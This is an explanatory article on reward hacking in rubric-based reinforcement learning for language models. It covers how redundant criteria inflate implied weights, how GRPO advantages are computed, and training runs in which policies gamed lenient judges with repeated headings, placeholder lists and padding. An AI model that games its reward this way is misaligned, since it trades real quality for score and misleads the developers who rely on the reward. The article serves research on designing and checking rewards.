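# Reward hacking from redundant criteria in multi-criteria reinforcement learning

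## Background: rewards built from several criteria

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system's rule for choosing what to do is its *policy*, and the score is the *reward*. A language model is itself the policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The *true objective* is what the designers actually want. They can rarely compute it, so they train on a computable stand-in, called a *proxy*, which often adds up scores on several requirements. If some of those requirements measure the same thing, that thing counts more than once, and the policy can learn to pursue it at the expense of the rest.

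Call each scored requirement a *criterion*; "the answer is correct" is one. Criterion k has a weight w_k and a score s_k, which is usually 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if not. The *composite reward* is the weighted average

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

With positive weights, the reward runs from 0 to 1. Dividing by the total weight puts prompts with long and short lists of criteria on the same scale. The weight that the designers assign to a criterion is its *nominal weight*. Much of what follows is about how far the nominal weight can differ from the criterion's influence in training.

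Designers combine criteria because few tasks can be captured by a single measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a toy example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 points respectively, a robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen earns 4. If only the kitchen earned points, the robot would have no reason to clean the other two rooms.

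Medical advice is a more realistic example. One training question describes a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the acidity too fast is also dangerous, so the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq. A good response has to get the arithmetic right, recommend the smaller dose and explain why the two differ. Comparing only its final number with an answer key would leave most of this unchecked.

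### Rubrics and judges

The bicarbonate question comes from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models on weighted lists of criteria, or *rubrics*, written separately for each prompt. A strong language model, given a reference answer, wrote each rubric. It was instructed to write 7 to 20 self-contained items and give each a weight. The medical dataset has about 20,000 questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. During training, a second language model, the *judge*, read each response and gave a *verdict* on whether it satisfied each criterion.

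Gunjal and colleagues turned verdicts into rewards in two ways. Explicit aggregation uses the formula above. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did best overall, with relative gains of up to 31% over a judge without a rubric on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations scored with physicians' rubrics. But nobody can read off how much each criterion counted in the implicit rating, whereas overlap in an explicit sum can at least be inspected.

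### One training step in numbers

Gunjal and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most of the rubric experiments discussed here also used. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the others. Groups of 16 responses are common, but a group of four is enough to show the arithmetic.

The table uses six of the seven criteria in the bicarbonate rubric, with their published weights, and omits a small penalty for a common mistake. The four responses are hypothetical. Response A does everything. Response B calculates and doses correctly but doesn't explain why the first dose is partial. Response C recommends a dose and explains it but doesn't show the calculation. Response D calculates the full requirement from the patient's values but doesn't recommend a dose.

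| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation steps | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
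| Points out of 22 | | 22 | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| Reward R | | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| R minus the group mean (0.68) | | +0.32 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.32 |
| Divided by the standard deviation (0.23) | | +1.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |

The last row holds the *advantages*. The update changes the model's parameters to make every token of A more likely, with a weight of 1.4, and every token of D less likely, with the same weight. The probabilities of B and C hardly change. A clipping rule limits how far one step can shift the probabilities, and most implementations also penalise drift from the starting model. The updated policy then generates the next group of samples.

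Dividing the rewards by the total weight does not change the advantages. In raw points, the group mean is 15 and the standard deviation is 5, which gives the same four advantages. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds for any divisor common to the whole group. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If the four rewards had differed by a tenth as much, the advantages would still have been 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards prompts whose responses vary little, and reports a proposal to stop dividing by the standard deviation, which has its own drawbacks. When all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and a small constant in the denominator prevents a division by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains.

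The formula criterion in the first row carries 5 of the 22 points, as much as any other, and all four responses satisfy it. Deleting it would reduce the totals to 17, 11, 9 and 3 and the mean from 15 to 10. Each response's deviation from the mean, and therefore its advantage, would stay the same, so the criterion has no effect on this step.

Yang and colleagues write this as a sum with one term per criterion. Each term is the response's verdict minus the group's average verdict on that criterion, multiplied by the criterion's weight. For response D, the missing dose lowers the sum by 3.75 points (5 × −0.75), the missing explanation by 2, the missing steps by 1.5 and the missing interpretation by 0.5. Using the patient's values adds 0.75, and the formula contributes zero. The sum is −7, which is D's distance from the mean. A criterion therefore affects training only where responses to the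 same prompt differ on it, however large its nominal weight, so it can matter early in training and stop contributing once every response passes.

Nominal weights may matter less in practice than the care people put into them suggests. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained policy scored 38.8% on a 1,000-prompt HealthBench subset, compared with 37.2% with the labels. This is a single comparison, and the small difference could have several explanations.

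### What counts as reward hacking

*Reward hacking* is the general name for a policy doing well on the proxy and badly on the true objective. Skalse and colleagues gave it a formal definition. Write J(π) for the average reward that policy π earns. A proxy and a true objective are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Policy π′ scores higher than π on the proxy but lower on the true objective, so moving from π to π′ looks like an improvement even though it makes the policy worse.

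In the cleaning robot example, such a reversal can come from leaving rooms out of the reward or from weighting them wrongly. Suppose all three rooms matter equally but the proxy reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the attic is worth half as much as the other two together. Now suppose the attic is truly worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, but the proxy gives 1 for each. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 against 1), although it is worth less (2.5 against 3). If the kitchen's true value were 2, the reversal would disappear even though the weights would still be wrong. A misweighted reward is therefore dangerous only if the error is large enough to reverse a choice that the policy actually faces.

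That reassurance depends on the robot having only eight possible policies. Skalse and colleagues also prove that once every randomised policy is available, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two is constant. Nearly every practical reward is hackable by this standard, so the definition makes clear what a reversal is but is little help in predicting whether training will find one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which is based on the outcome of optimisation. Under this definition, the proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, and hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy yields a policy with lower true reward than the reference. If optimisation first raises the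 true reward above the reference policy's and then loses half of that gain, there has been a reversal in Skalse's sense but no hacking in Laidlaw's.

### Three faults that look alike from outside

At least three different faults in a reward can make it climb during training while quality drops, so this pattern alone is not enough to identify the fault.

One problem is that the total reward can count the same property too many times, giving it more influence than the designers intended, even if each criterion is sensible and every verdict is correct. The effect is the same as the robot's weighting error, although here nobody entered a wrong weight.

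A rubric can also omit a desired property. A rubric with no criterion for concision doesn't reward a policy for being brief, so a long response that meets one more criterion will score higher than a short one that does not.

The remaining source of error is the judge, which can give wrong verdicts even when the list is good. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by comparing candidate judges with the majority vote of three frontier models, on responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini, the cheap judge that supplied the rewards for both Gunjal and Yang, wrongly accepted a criterion in 10.3% of medical verdicts and 19.8% of science verdicts. For GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model, the figures were 4.8% and 5.5%. Studies of this kind compare a *training judge*, whose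 verdicts supply the reward, with a stronger *gold judge*, which is used only as a check. A criterion that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects is an *overclaim*. The gold judge can also be wrong, so an overclaim is strong evidence of an error but not proof.

Redundant criteria and lenient judging need different fixes. Even a flawless judge will count a property three times if three criteria cover it, and removing the duplicates will not make a lenient judge strict. The two faults also compound each other. If a judge is lenient about thoroughness and three criteria cover it, one easy trick can be rewarded three times.

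Existing measurements only partly separate wrong verdicts, missing criteria and over-counted criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish "verifier failure" (wrong verdicts) from "rubric-design limitations", which they detect when strong judges given the rubric prefer one response and strong judges without it prefer another. Either a missing property or an over-counted one would produce that disagreement, so their test can show that the rubric is at fault but not which of these two flaws it has.

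A composite reward can also fail without any of these faults. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked small language models for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. A model trained on correctness alone worked it out correctly in 205 tokens. A model trained on correctness plus a bonus for staying under 200 tokens gave a wrong answer in 8 tokens, without showing any working. The two criteria do not overlap, and both scores were accurate. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the sum itself, which rewards brevity as much as correctness even though brevity is far easier to achieve. Anyone claiming that redundancy caused a particular failure has to rule out this cause as well.

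### Why two criteria may agree

Two criteria can receive the same verdict on most responses for at least four reasons, only some of which make one criterion redundant.

*Exact duplicates* are criteria that state the same requirement, sometimes in different words, such as "recommends about 150 mEq" and "advises an initial dose of roughly 150 mEq". A response will pass both or fail both unless the judge makes a mistake.

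*Nested criteria* overlap in one direction. In the bicarbonate rubric, a response that shows the multiplication leading to 780 must also have applied the formula, so it earns both the 3 points and the 5 points. But a response can apply the formula without showing the working, as response C does. The second criterion therefore adds some information, but less than its weight suggests. Automatic rubric writing may encourage this overlap. Gunjal and colleagues instructed their rubric-writing model to produce at least seven self-contained items, but did not tell it to avoid overlap.

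Criteria with a *common cause* are different requirements that one behaviour happens to satisfy, and writing longer responses is the obvious candidate for that behaviour. Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria about completeness, or about whether a response mentions some item, are associated with longer responses that make more claims. "Mentions side effects" and "mentions alternatives" are different requirements, and a doctor might want both, but a policy that writes more will tend to satisfy both. Whether to call them redundant depends on whether the designers value the two kinds of content separately or would be rewarding length twice.

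Lastly, criteria can correlate because of *general quality*. Responses that are good in one respect tend to be good in others, so correctness and clarity will correlate across a mix of strong and weak answers even though neither implies the other. Removing one because it correlates with the other would be a mistake. The correlation holds for the responses sampled so far, but a policy rewarded for clarity can learn to write clear answers that are incorrect.

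Correlations between verdicts are not enough to distinguish these four cases. It also helps to consider whether a response could satisfy one criterion and fail the other. If the criteria are duplicates, no response can. If they are nested, a response can satisfy the looser criterion and fail the stricter one, but not the reverse. If they share a common cause or reflect general quality, such a response is easy to describe but rare in the sample. Below, *redundant criteria* are criteria that largely reward the same property, whether or not their wording is alike, and a *block* is a group of redundant criteria treated as one unit.

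### A running example

One small reward will serve for the calculations from here on. It has five criteria of equal weight:

- the response covers every relevant aspect of the question;
- the response gives enough detail on each point;
- the response leaves out nothing the reader would need;
- the answer is correct;
- the response is concise.

The list above is invented but plausible. Gunjal and colleagues tested a fixed rubric of four equally weighted criteria, covering correctness, completeness with sufficient detail, concision and practical usefulness. Splitting the completeness criterion into finer requirements would produce a similar list.

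The designer wants thoroughness, correctness and concision to count equally, a third each. Each of the five criteria has a nominal weight of one fifth, but the first three all reward thoroughness. A property's *implied weight* is the total weight of all the criteria that reward it. Here, that is three fifths for thoroughness and one fifth each for correctness and concision. If the three thoroughness criteria always receive the same verdict t, and c and b are the verdicts on correctness and concision, the composite reward is R = (3t + c + b)/5, while the true objective is (t + c + b)/3.

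## How repeated criteria change what a policy is trained to do

### From nominal weights to implied weights

In the running example, each criterion rewards exactly one property, so counting the criteria for each property gives the implied weights. Many criteria, however, reward a mixture of properties. For example, "Explains how it reached the answer" favours thorough responses and also correct ones. Basic linear algebra gives the implied weights in both cases.

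Let z be the list of underlying properties, each measured from 0 to 1. Suppose that every score is a mixture of these properties, so that s = Az. The entry A_kj is the *loading* of criterion k on property j, meaning how much the score on k rises when property j goes from 0 to 1. If the weights w add up to 1, the composite reward is

R = wᵀs = wᵀAz = (Aᵀw)ᵀz

The reward is therefore a weighted sum of the properties, and Aᵀw holds their implied weights. For example, the implied weight of thoroughness is the sum, over all criteria, of each criterion's nominal weight times its loading on thoroughness.

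| Criterion | Nominal weight | Thoroughness | Correctness | Concision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers every relevant aspect | 1/5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives enough detail | 1/5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves out nothing needed | 1/5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is correct | 1/5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is concise | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Implied weight | | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Weight the designer wanted | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Partial overlap produces a smaller error. If the designer replaces "leaves out nothing needed" with "explains how it reached the answer", and the new criterion depends half on thoroughness and half on correctness, the implied weights become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

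In the bicarbonate rubric, three criteria concern the calculation: applying the formula (5 points), showing the steps (3) and using the patient's values (3). Together they are worth 11 of the 22 points, while the recommended dose is worth 5. A doctor might defend that ratio, but it could easily be a by-product of splitting the calculation into three items, because the model that wrote the rubric weighted each item separately.

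The formula is an approximation, because verdicts are usually yes or no and can't follow a smooth mixture exactly. Nobody observes the loadings directly, and they can change during training. For example, the criterion "gives enough detail" may track thoroughness well in the starting model's responses, then track padding once the policy has learned to pad.

### Double counting in decision analysis

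Decision analysts knew about this problem long before anyone trained a language model on a rubric. Their field helps people choose between options, such as transport schemes or sites for nuclear waste, that differ on several objectives. The British government's manual *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) credits Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa with the first complete account of the method, in 1976. In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues list requirements for a good set of objectives, drawn from textbooks that include a later edition of Keeney and Raiffa's book. One requirement is non-redundancy, which rules out both double counting and partial overlap.

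*Multi-criteria analysis* gives the example of road scheme appraisals, which sometimes list the number of accidents avoided and the money saved by avoiding them as separate items. Both entries help readers understand the scheme, but adding them together gives safety too much weight. The manual therefore recommends removing the duplication before anyone uses the table to make a choice.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which deals with indices that rank countries, shows that if two perfectly correlated indicators have weights w₁ and w₂, the single dimension they measure has weight w₁ + w₂. This sum is the implied weight for a block of two. The handbook adds that equal weights on the indicators can produce unequal weights on the dimensions, as they do in the running example, because a dimension with more indicators counts for more.

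People do not reliably correct for repeated criteria when they assign weights. Marttunen and colleagues cite experiments on *splitting bias*, in which dividing an objective into parts could raise its total weight even though the parts added no new information. They also note that stakeholders sometimes add objectives to favour the option they already prefer. The experiments tested human judges, so language models may or may not show the same bias when they write rubrics.

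A high correlation does not prove double counting. In the OECD handbook's example of an index of countries' readiness for electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. Yet the two may reflect different aspects of adopting technology and each deserve full weight. The handbook recommends examining what the indicators mean as well as how they correlate. The same caution applies to *whitening*, a transformation that removes correlations between scores automatically.

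*Multi-criteria analysis* gives a test for whether two overlapping criteria count the same thing twice. Its example is a drug company that scores new compounds on commercial value and medical need, which overlap because drugs that many patients need tend to sell. Suppose two compounds have the same cost, expected return and other scores, but one meets a greater medical need. If the company prefers that one, medical need has a value of its own. The same test applies to rubrics. Suppose two responses cover the same aspects and are equally correct and concise, but one goes into more detail on each point. If the designer has no preference between them, there is no reason to keep both the coverage criterion and the detail criterion at full weight.

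In a public appraisal, the options usually exist before anyone scores them, so double counting a criterion can at worst lead to choosing the wrong option. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the responses being scored, and each update makes high-scoring responses more common. An error in the criteria weights can therefore change which responses the policy produces as well as how they rank.

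### A reversed ranking

Suppose one response to a question is thorough but wrong and long-winded, and another is correct and concise but leaves things out. Under the five criteria, the first scores 3/5 and the second 2/5. If the designer merges the three thoroughness criteria into one, the scores become 1/3 and 2/3. In a GRPO group containing only these two responses, the thorough one has an advantage of +1 with all five criteria and −1 after the merge, so training reinforces the thorough response in the first case and the correct, concise one in the second.

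With only two copies, there would be four criteria and both responses would score 2/4. The third copy turns this tie into a reversal. Even with three copies, outright reversals are rare. The three properties have eight possible combinations of verdicts, which form 28 pairs, and only the pair above changes order. In four more pairs, the designer values both responses equally, but the copies give the thorough one a higher score.

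One bad pair in 28 can matter because a policy assigns probabilities to responses and can make many small trades. Suppose a change in style makes one more response in every hundred thorough and two fewer correct. The composite reward goes up, because it weights thoroughness three times as heavily as correctness, while the true objective goes down. Any trade that gives up between one and three units of correctness per unit of thoroughness has this effect. The OECD handbook makes the general point that weights in a sum are rates of exchange, though people usually choose them as measures of importance.

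*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with two answers about longer hours. The answer that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks scores lower than a less informative one whose recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. This example is an illustration, not a training result, and it weights the criteria equally. The paper also describes a response that gets the capital of France wrong but beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. A heading and a closing are different properties, so the problem in this case is not redundancy but too little weight on factual correctness compared with style. A reversed ranking is therefore evidence of bad weights, but it does not by itself show that criteria overlap.

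### Dividing a limited effort

A policy in training also has to improve at some things before others. A small model of effort shows how copies affect this. Leave concision out, and let a policy divide one unit of effort between thoroughness and correctness. Effort here stands for whatever is scarce, such as space in the response or capacity in the model. If a share e goes to thoroughness, the policy reaches

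thoroughness = √e, correctness = √(1 − e)

The square roots represent diminishing returns. A quarter of the effort takes a property halfway to its maximum, and the second half costs the other three quarters. The true value is the sum of the two properties. With weights w_t and w_c, the reward is w_t√e + w_c√(1 − e). It reaches its maximum where moving a little effort from one property to the other no longer helps:

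w_t / (2√e) = w_c / (2√(1 − e)), which gives e / (1 − e) = (w_t / w_c)²

The ratio of efforts is the square of the ratio of weights. Equal weights split effort evenly, and including the thoroughness criterion three times splits it nine to one in favor of thoroughness.

| Copies of thoroughness | Best effort split | Thoroughness | Correctness | Reward at an even split | Reward at the best split | True value at the best split |
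|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50/50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 80/20 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 2.12 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 90/10 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 2.83 | 3.16 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 96/4 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 4.24 | 5.10 | 1.18 |

With three copies, moving from the even split to the split with the highest reward raises the reward from 2.83 to 3.16 and lowers the true value from 1.41 to 1.26. That is a loss of about 11% in true value, but correctness falls by more than half. The first extra copy reduces correctness the most, from 0.71 to 0.45.

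The size of the effect depends on the returns to effort. If returns diminish faster, so that each property grows with the fourth root of effort, three copies give a split of about 81 to 19. If returns don't diminish at all, the policy puts all its effort into thoroughness even when thoroughness has only slightly more weight. Nobody knows which curve describes a given language model, so the example shows the direction of the error but not its likely size.

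Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a closely related model, in which several desirable attributes compete for limited resources. In their example, a content recommender affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. Square-root returns impose the same kind of limit, because the squares of thoroughness and correctness add up to 1. They examined what happens when a proxy omits some attributes. The proxy in the example includes only revenue and engagement quality, and optimising it first raises total utility and then lowers it. They proved that if such an optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

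Repeating thoroughness is a milder fault than omitting correctness, because correctness keeps some weight and the policy still learns to improve it. But each additional copy of thoroughness reduces the relative weight of correctness, and with enough copies that weight approaches zero, as if correctness had been omitted.

### The course of training

Most policies start well short of the limit, unlike the even-split baseline. Suppose the starting model has thoroughness and correctness of 0.30 each, for a true value of 0.60, and that training always moves in the direction that raises the three-copy reward fastest. Both properties improve, thoroughness three times as fast as correctness, until the policy reaches the limit at about 0.87 and 0.49, where the true value is 1.36. From there it can improve thoroughness only by giving up correctness. It moves along the limit to 0.95 and 0.32, and the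 true value falls to 1.26.

The reward rises throughout training, from 1.20 to 3.10 to 3.16. The final stage adds only 0.06 to the reward and lowers the true value by 0.10. The finished model still has twice the true value of the starting one, so a developer who compares those two would not call the result reward hacking under Laidlaw's definition. The loss shows up only in comparison with an earlier checkpoint or with a model trained on the merged criteria, which would have reached a true value of 1.41.

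Penalising drift from the starting model reduces the effect without removing it. With a standard penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(R/λ), where R is the response's reward, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses this kind of penalty when the reward is αq + (1 − α)s, where q is what people actually find acceptable and s is a spurious feature. The spurious term further tilts the trained policy towards responses with high s. In the paper's two-response example, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

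The running example fits this form, with α = 0.6:

R = (3t + c + b)/5 = 0.6 × (t + c + b)/3 + 0.4 × t

The designer wants thoroughness, so it isn't spurious, but the last term rewards it more than intended. This extra reward multiplies the relative probability of every thorough response by exp(0.4/λ), which is about 55 when λ is 0.1 and 2.7 when λ is 0.4. Take the thorough response and the correct, concise one from the reversed ranking, and suppose the starting model produces them equally often. At λ = 0.1, a policy trained on the copied criteria chooses the thorough response in 88% of the cases where it produces one of the two, while a policy trained on the true objective would choose the concise one in 97%. At λ = 0.4, these figures fall to 62% and 70%. A stronger penalty therefore weakens the policy's preference for the wrong response but doesn't remove it, and also limits what the policy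 could have learned from a good reward.

### Misweighting in trained agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, use the term *misweighting* for rewards like this, where a proxy captures the same aims as the true reward but assigns them the wrong relative importance. Their other two classes of misspecification are *ontological* errors, where the proxy uses a different measure for the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time, and errors of *scope*, where it measures the right thing in only part of the domain, such as congestion on highways but not on local streets.

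Pan and colleagues put the wrong weight directly into the reward, for example by making the penalty for acceleration too small, whereas redundant criteria produce a wrong weight indirectly. If the copies always agree, both methods give the same reward function, so results for directly misweighted rewards should apply to exact duplicates. It is less certain that they apply to criteria that only partly overlap.

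Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management and an Atari game. Four of the rewards were misweighted, and the paper's summary reports a drop in true reward for only one of them, a traffic reward with too small a penalty for changing lanes. The other five had ontological or scope errors, and four of those led to a drop. In this small sample, misweighting lowered true reward less often than errors in what the reward measured.

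Other results in the same work are less reassuring. In the Atari game, one of the three apparently harmless cases, the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. When Pan and colleagues varied the length of training, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell, as in the effort example. For a separate test of ways to detect bad policies, one of the researchers labelled policies trained in the traffic and pandemic simulations as acceptable or problematic, based on each policy's true reward relative to the others, and left out ambiguous cases. In the two misweighted traffic tasks, 16 of 22 policies were labelled problematic. Whether misweighting does harm seems to depend on the length of training and the agent's capability, as well as on the weights.

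Pan and colleagues also found that reward hacking occurred even when the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation. The five-criterion reward shows how this can happen. If each of the three properties appears independently in half of all responses, the composite reward and the true objective have a correlation of 0.87. A designer checking the reward on a sample would find that reassuring. But the two rewards can diverge without limit on behaviour that the reference policy never shows, as Liu and colleagues point out, and training can move a policy towards that behaviour.

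### What standardising the reward leaves in place

Since GRPO's standardisation cancels any factor common to the whole reward, one might hope that it also cancels the extra weight on thoroughness. It does not. The advantage of a response in the running example is

[3(t − t̄) + (c − c̄) + (b − b̄)] / (5σ_R)

where bars denote group averages and σ_R is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by σ_R leaves the ratio of 3 to 1 to 1 inside the brackets untouched. The following group of four shows the consequence.

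| Response | Reward with copies | Advantage with copies | Reward after merging | Advantage after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough and correct | 4/5 | +1.3 | 2/3 | +1.0 |
| Thorough only | 3/5 | +0.4 | 1/3 | −1.0 |
| Correct and concise | 2/5 | −0.4 | 2/3 | +1.0 |
| Concise only | 1/5 | −1.3 | 1/3 | −1.0 |

With the copies, the update raises the probability of the response that is only thorough and lowers that of the correct, concise one. Merging the copies reverses both effects. The advantages in the two columns have the same mean and standard deviation, so a developer who monitors only those figures would see no difference.

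Each property appears in half of these responses. In practice, some properties vary more than others, and a property's influence also depends on its *variance share*, the fraction of the reward's variation that comes from it. Standardising each criterion before adding them would even out differences in spread, but three copies of a criterion would still count three times as much as one.

### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

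Someone might defend the three thoroughness criteria as a precaution, on the grounds that three verdicts are more reliable than one. That would be a good argument if the judge's mistakes on them were independent. Suppose each score contains an error with variance σ², and the errors on any two criteria have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error across r criteria combines r individual variances and r(r − 1) covariances:

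[rσ² + r(r − 1)ρσ²] / r² = σ²(1 + (r − 1)ρ) / r

Averaging five criteria with independent errors reduces the error variance to 0.2σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 0.84σ², so the five criteria are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Adding more criteria with the same correlation helps very little, because the variance cannot fall below ρσ², which is 0.8σ² here.

Redundant criteria are likely to share errors, since the same judge reads the same response for all of them. If length and confident headings mislead the judge about coverage, they will probably mislead it about detail too. The correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration, and the real figure will vary with the judge and the rubric.

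A favourable result from several criteria is more credible when their errors are independent. If half of all responses are thorough, and a judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest, a response accepted once is 90% likely to be thorough. Three acceptances with independent errors raise that probability to 99.9%. Three acceptances from criteria that always agree leave it at 90%, even though the composite reward has risen by three fifths.

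Training makes the problem worse than these figures show. Averaging protects against random errors, but reinforcement learning favours responses that score much higher than they should. If each of the three thoroughness criteria wrongly accepts a poor response 10% of the time, the response passes all three once in a thousand attempts when the errors are independent and once in ten when they are identical. GRPO then reinforces whatever the passing responses have in common. A trick that exploits the shared error earns 3/5 of the maximum reward, three times as much as getting the answer right.

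Several measurements of one property can still be worthwhile if their errors differ, for instance because they rely on different judges or evidence. The designer can average them and give the average a single weight of one third, which keeps the gain in accuracy without counting thoroughness three times.

### When copies do no harm

Repeated criteria are harmless if the designer wants the extra weight. If thoroughness is meant to count for 60% of the reward, a rubric that reaches 60% through repetition is correct, though awkward. A colleague who later deletes an apparent duplicate could unintentionally change the weights.

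Copies have no effect on an update if every response in the group satisfies them, as with the formula criterion in the bicarbonate rubric. *Multi-criteria analysis* advises caution before deleting a criterion on which all the options perform equally well, because new options may differ on it. A policy in training keeps producing new responses, so copies that had no effect on earlier updates can affect later ones. Suppose every response is thorough, and then one sample drops some unnecessary material and becomes correct and concise, but fails the three thoroughness criteria. It loses three points and gains two, so GRPO makes it less likely, although the designer would have preferred it.

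Finally, extra weight does little damage when the properties do not compete. If the policy can learn to write responses that are thorough, correct and concise, those responses earn full marks with or without the copies, so both versions of the reward have the same best outcome. In the effort example, thoroughness and correctness competed only because they shared a budget. If each could reach 1 without reducing the other, every set of positive weights would lead to the same result, and the copies would affect only which property improved first. Correctness and clear formatting may come close to this, but thoroughness and concision usually compete because covering another point takes more words.

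## What happens to behaviour: evidence from training runs

In the effort model, the reward keeps climbing while the true value rises and then falls. Several groups reported the same pattern in 2026 after training language models on rewards with many parts. Overlap between criteria is one possible cause, but these runs also involved lenient judges, missing criteria and points that were easy to earn. The studies differ in how many of those causes they can separate.

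### Two judges scoring the same answers

The clearest training curves come from *Rubric Dropout*, in which Yang and colleagues test a remedy that leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. Their comparison runs, which used the full rubric throughout, show what happens without the remedy. They trained open-weight Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria and the science rubrics about 27.

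Every 20 steps, the current model answered a separate set of questions, and both GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, scored the answers. Sonnet costs 20 times as much per token and would have been too expensive for scoring every response in training. The test questions came from other benchmarks, with 1,000 from HealthBench-Hard for the medical models and 368 from ResearchQA, a collection of scholarly questions, for the science models. Their rubrics share no criteria with the training rubrics, so a model could not raise its gold score just by learning the training criteria.

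The larger medical model improved according to both judges for about 240 steps. Its gold score then fell from a peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points. The science model's gold score fell further, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% by step 600. The smaller models also ended below their best scores.

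| Model size | Medical: best gold score | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best gold score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

Comparing a best score with an average slightly exaggerates the decline, because the highest of 30 noisy readings is partly due to luck. This matters for the medical drops of three to five points but hardly affects the science drops of 16 to 22. Over the same late period, the average reward on the training prompts was between 93% and 98% in all six runs, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen nothing wrong.

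At step 600, Yang and colleagues compared the two judges criterion by criterion. On the medical questions, GPT-4o-mini judged 87.7% of the criteria met, and the gold judge 48.7%. Overclaims, which only GPT-4o-mini judged met, made up 41.5% of all criteria, while those only the gold judge judged met made up 2.5%. On the science questions, overclaims made up 43.4% and the reverse 0.1%. Almost all the disagreement was therefore in the policy's favour.

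The late answers were mostly repeated headings and lists of placeholders instead of content, and every late science answer reached the length limit. Yang and colleagues link this to generic criteria such as "uses clear language" and "well-organized", which recur across many prompts. A model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can earn those points on any question. Unlike redundancy within a rubric, repetition across prompts doesn't change any property's implied weight on a single prompt, but it gives the policy many more chances to learn the same behaviour.

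### What a biased judge can explain

The gold judge makes mistakes too, so one might suspect that the falling curve is an artefact of its bias. Yang and colleagues answer that a fixed bias shifts a curve up or down without bending it. The argument also works for judges whose mistakes occur at a fixed rate. Let q be the fraction of criteria that the answers really satisfy. If a judge wrongly accepts a fraction a of the failed criteria and wrongly rejects a fraction b of the satisfied ones, the fraction it accepts is

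a + (1 − a − b)q

As long as a + b < 1, this number rises and falls with q. For example, if q goes from 0.30 to 0.40, the score from a lenient judge with a = 0.5 and b = 0 rises from 0.65 to 0.70, and the score from a strict judge with a = 0 and b = 0.1 rises from 0.27 to 0.36.

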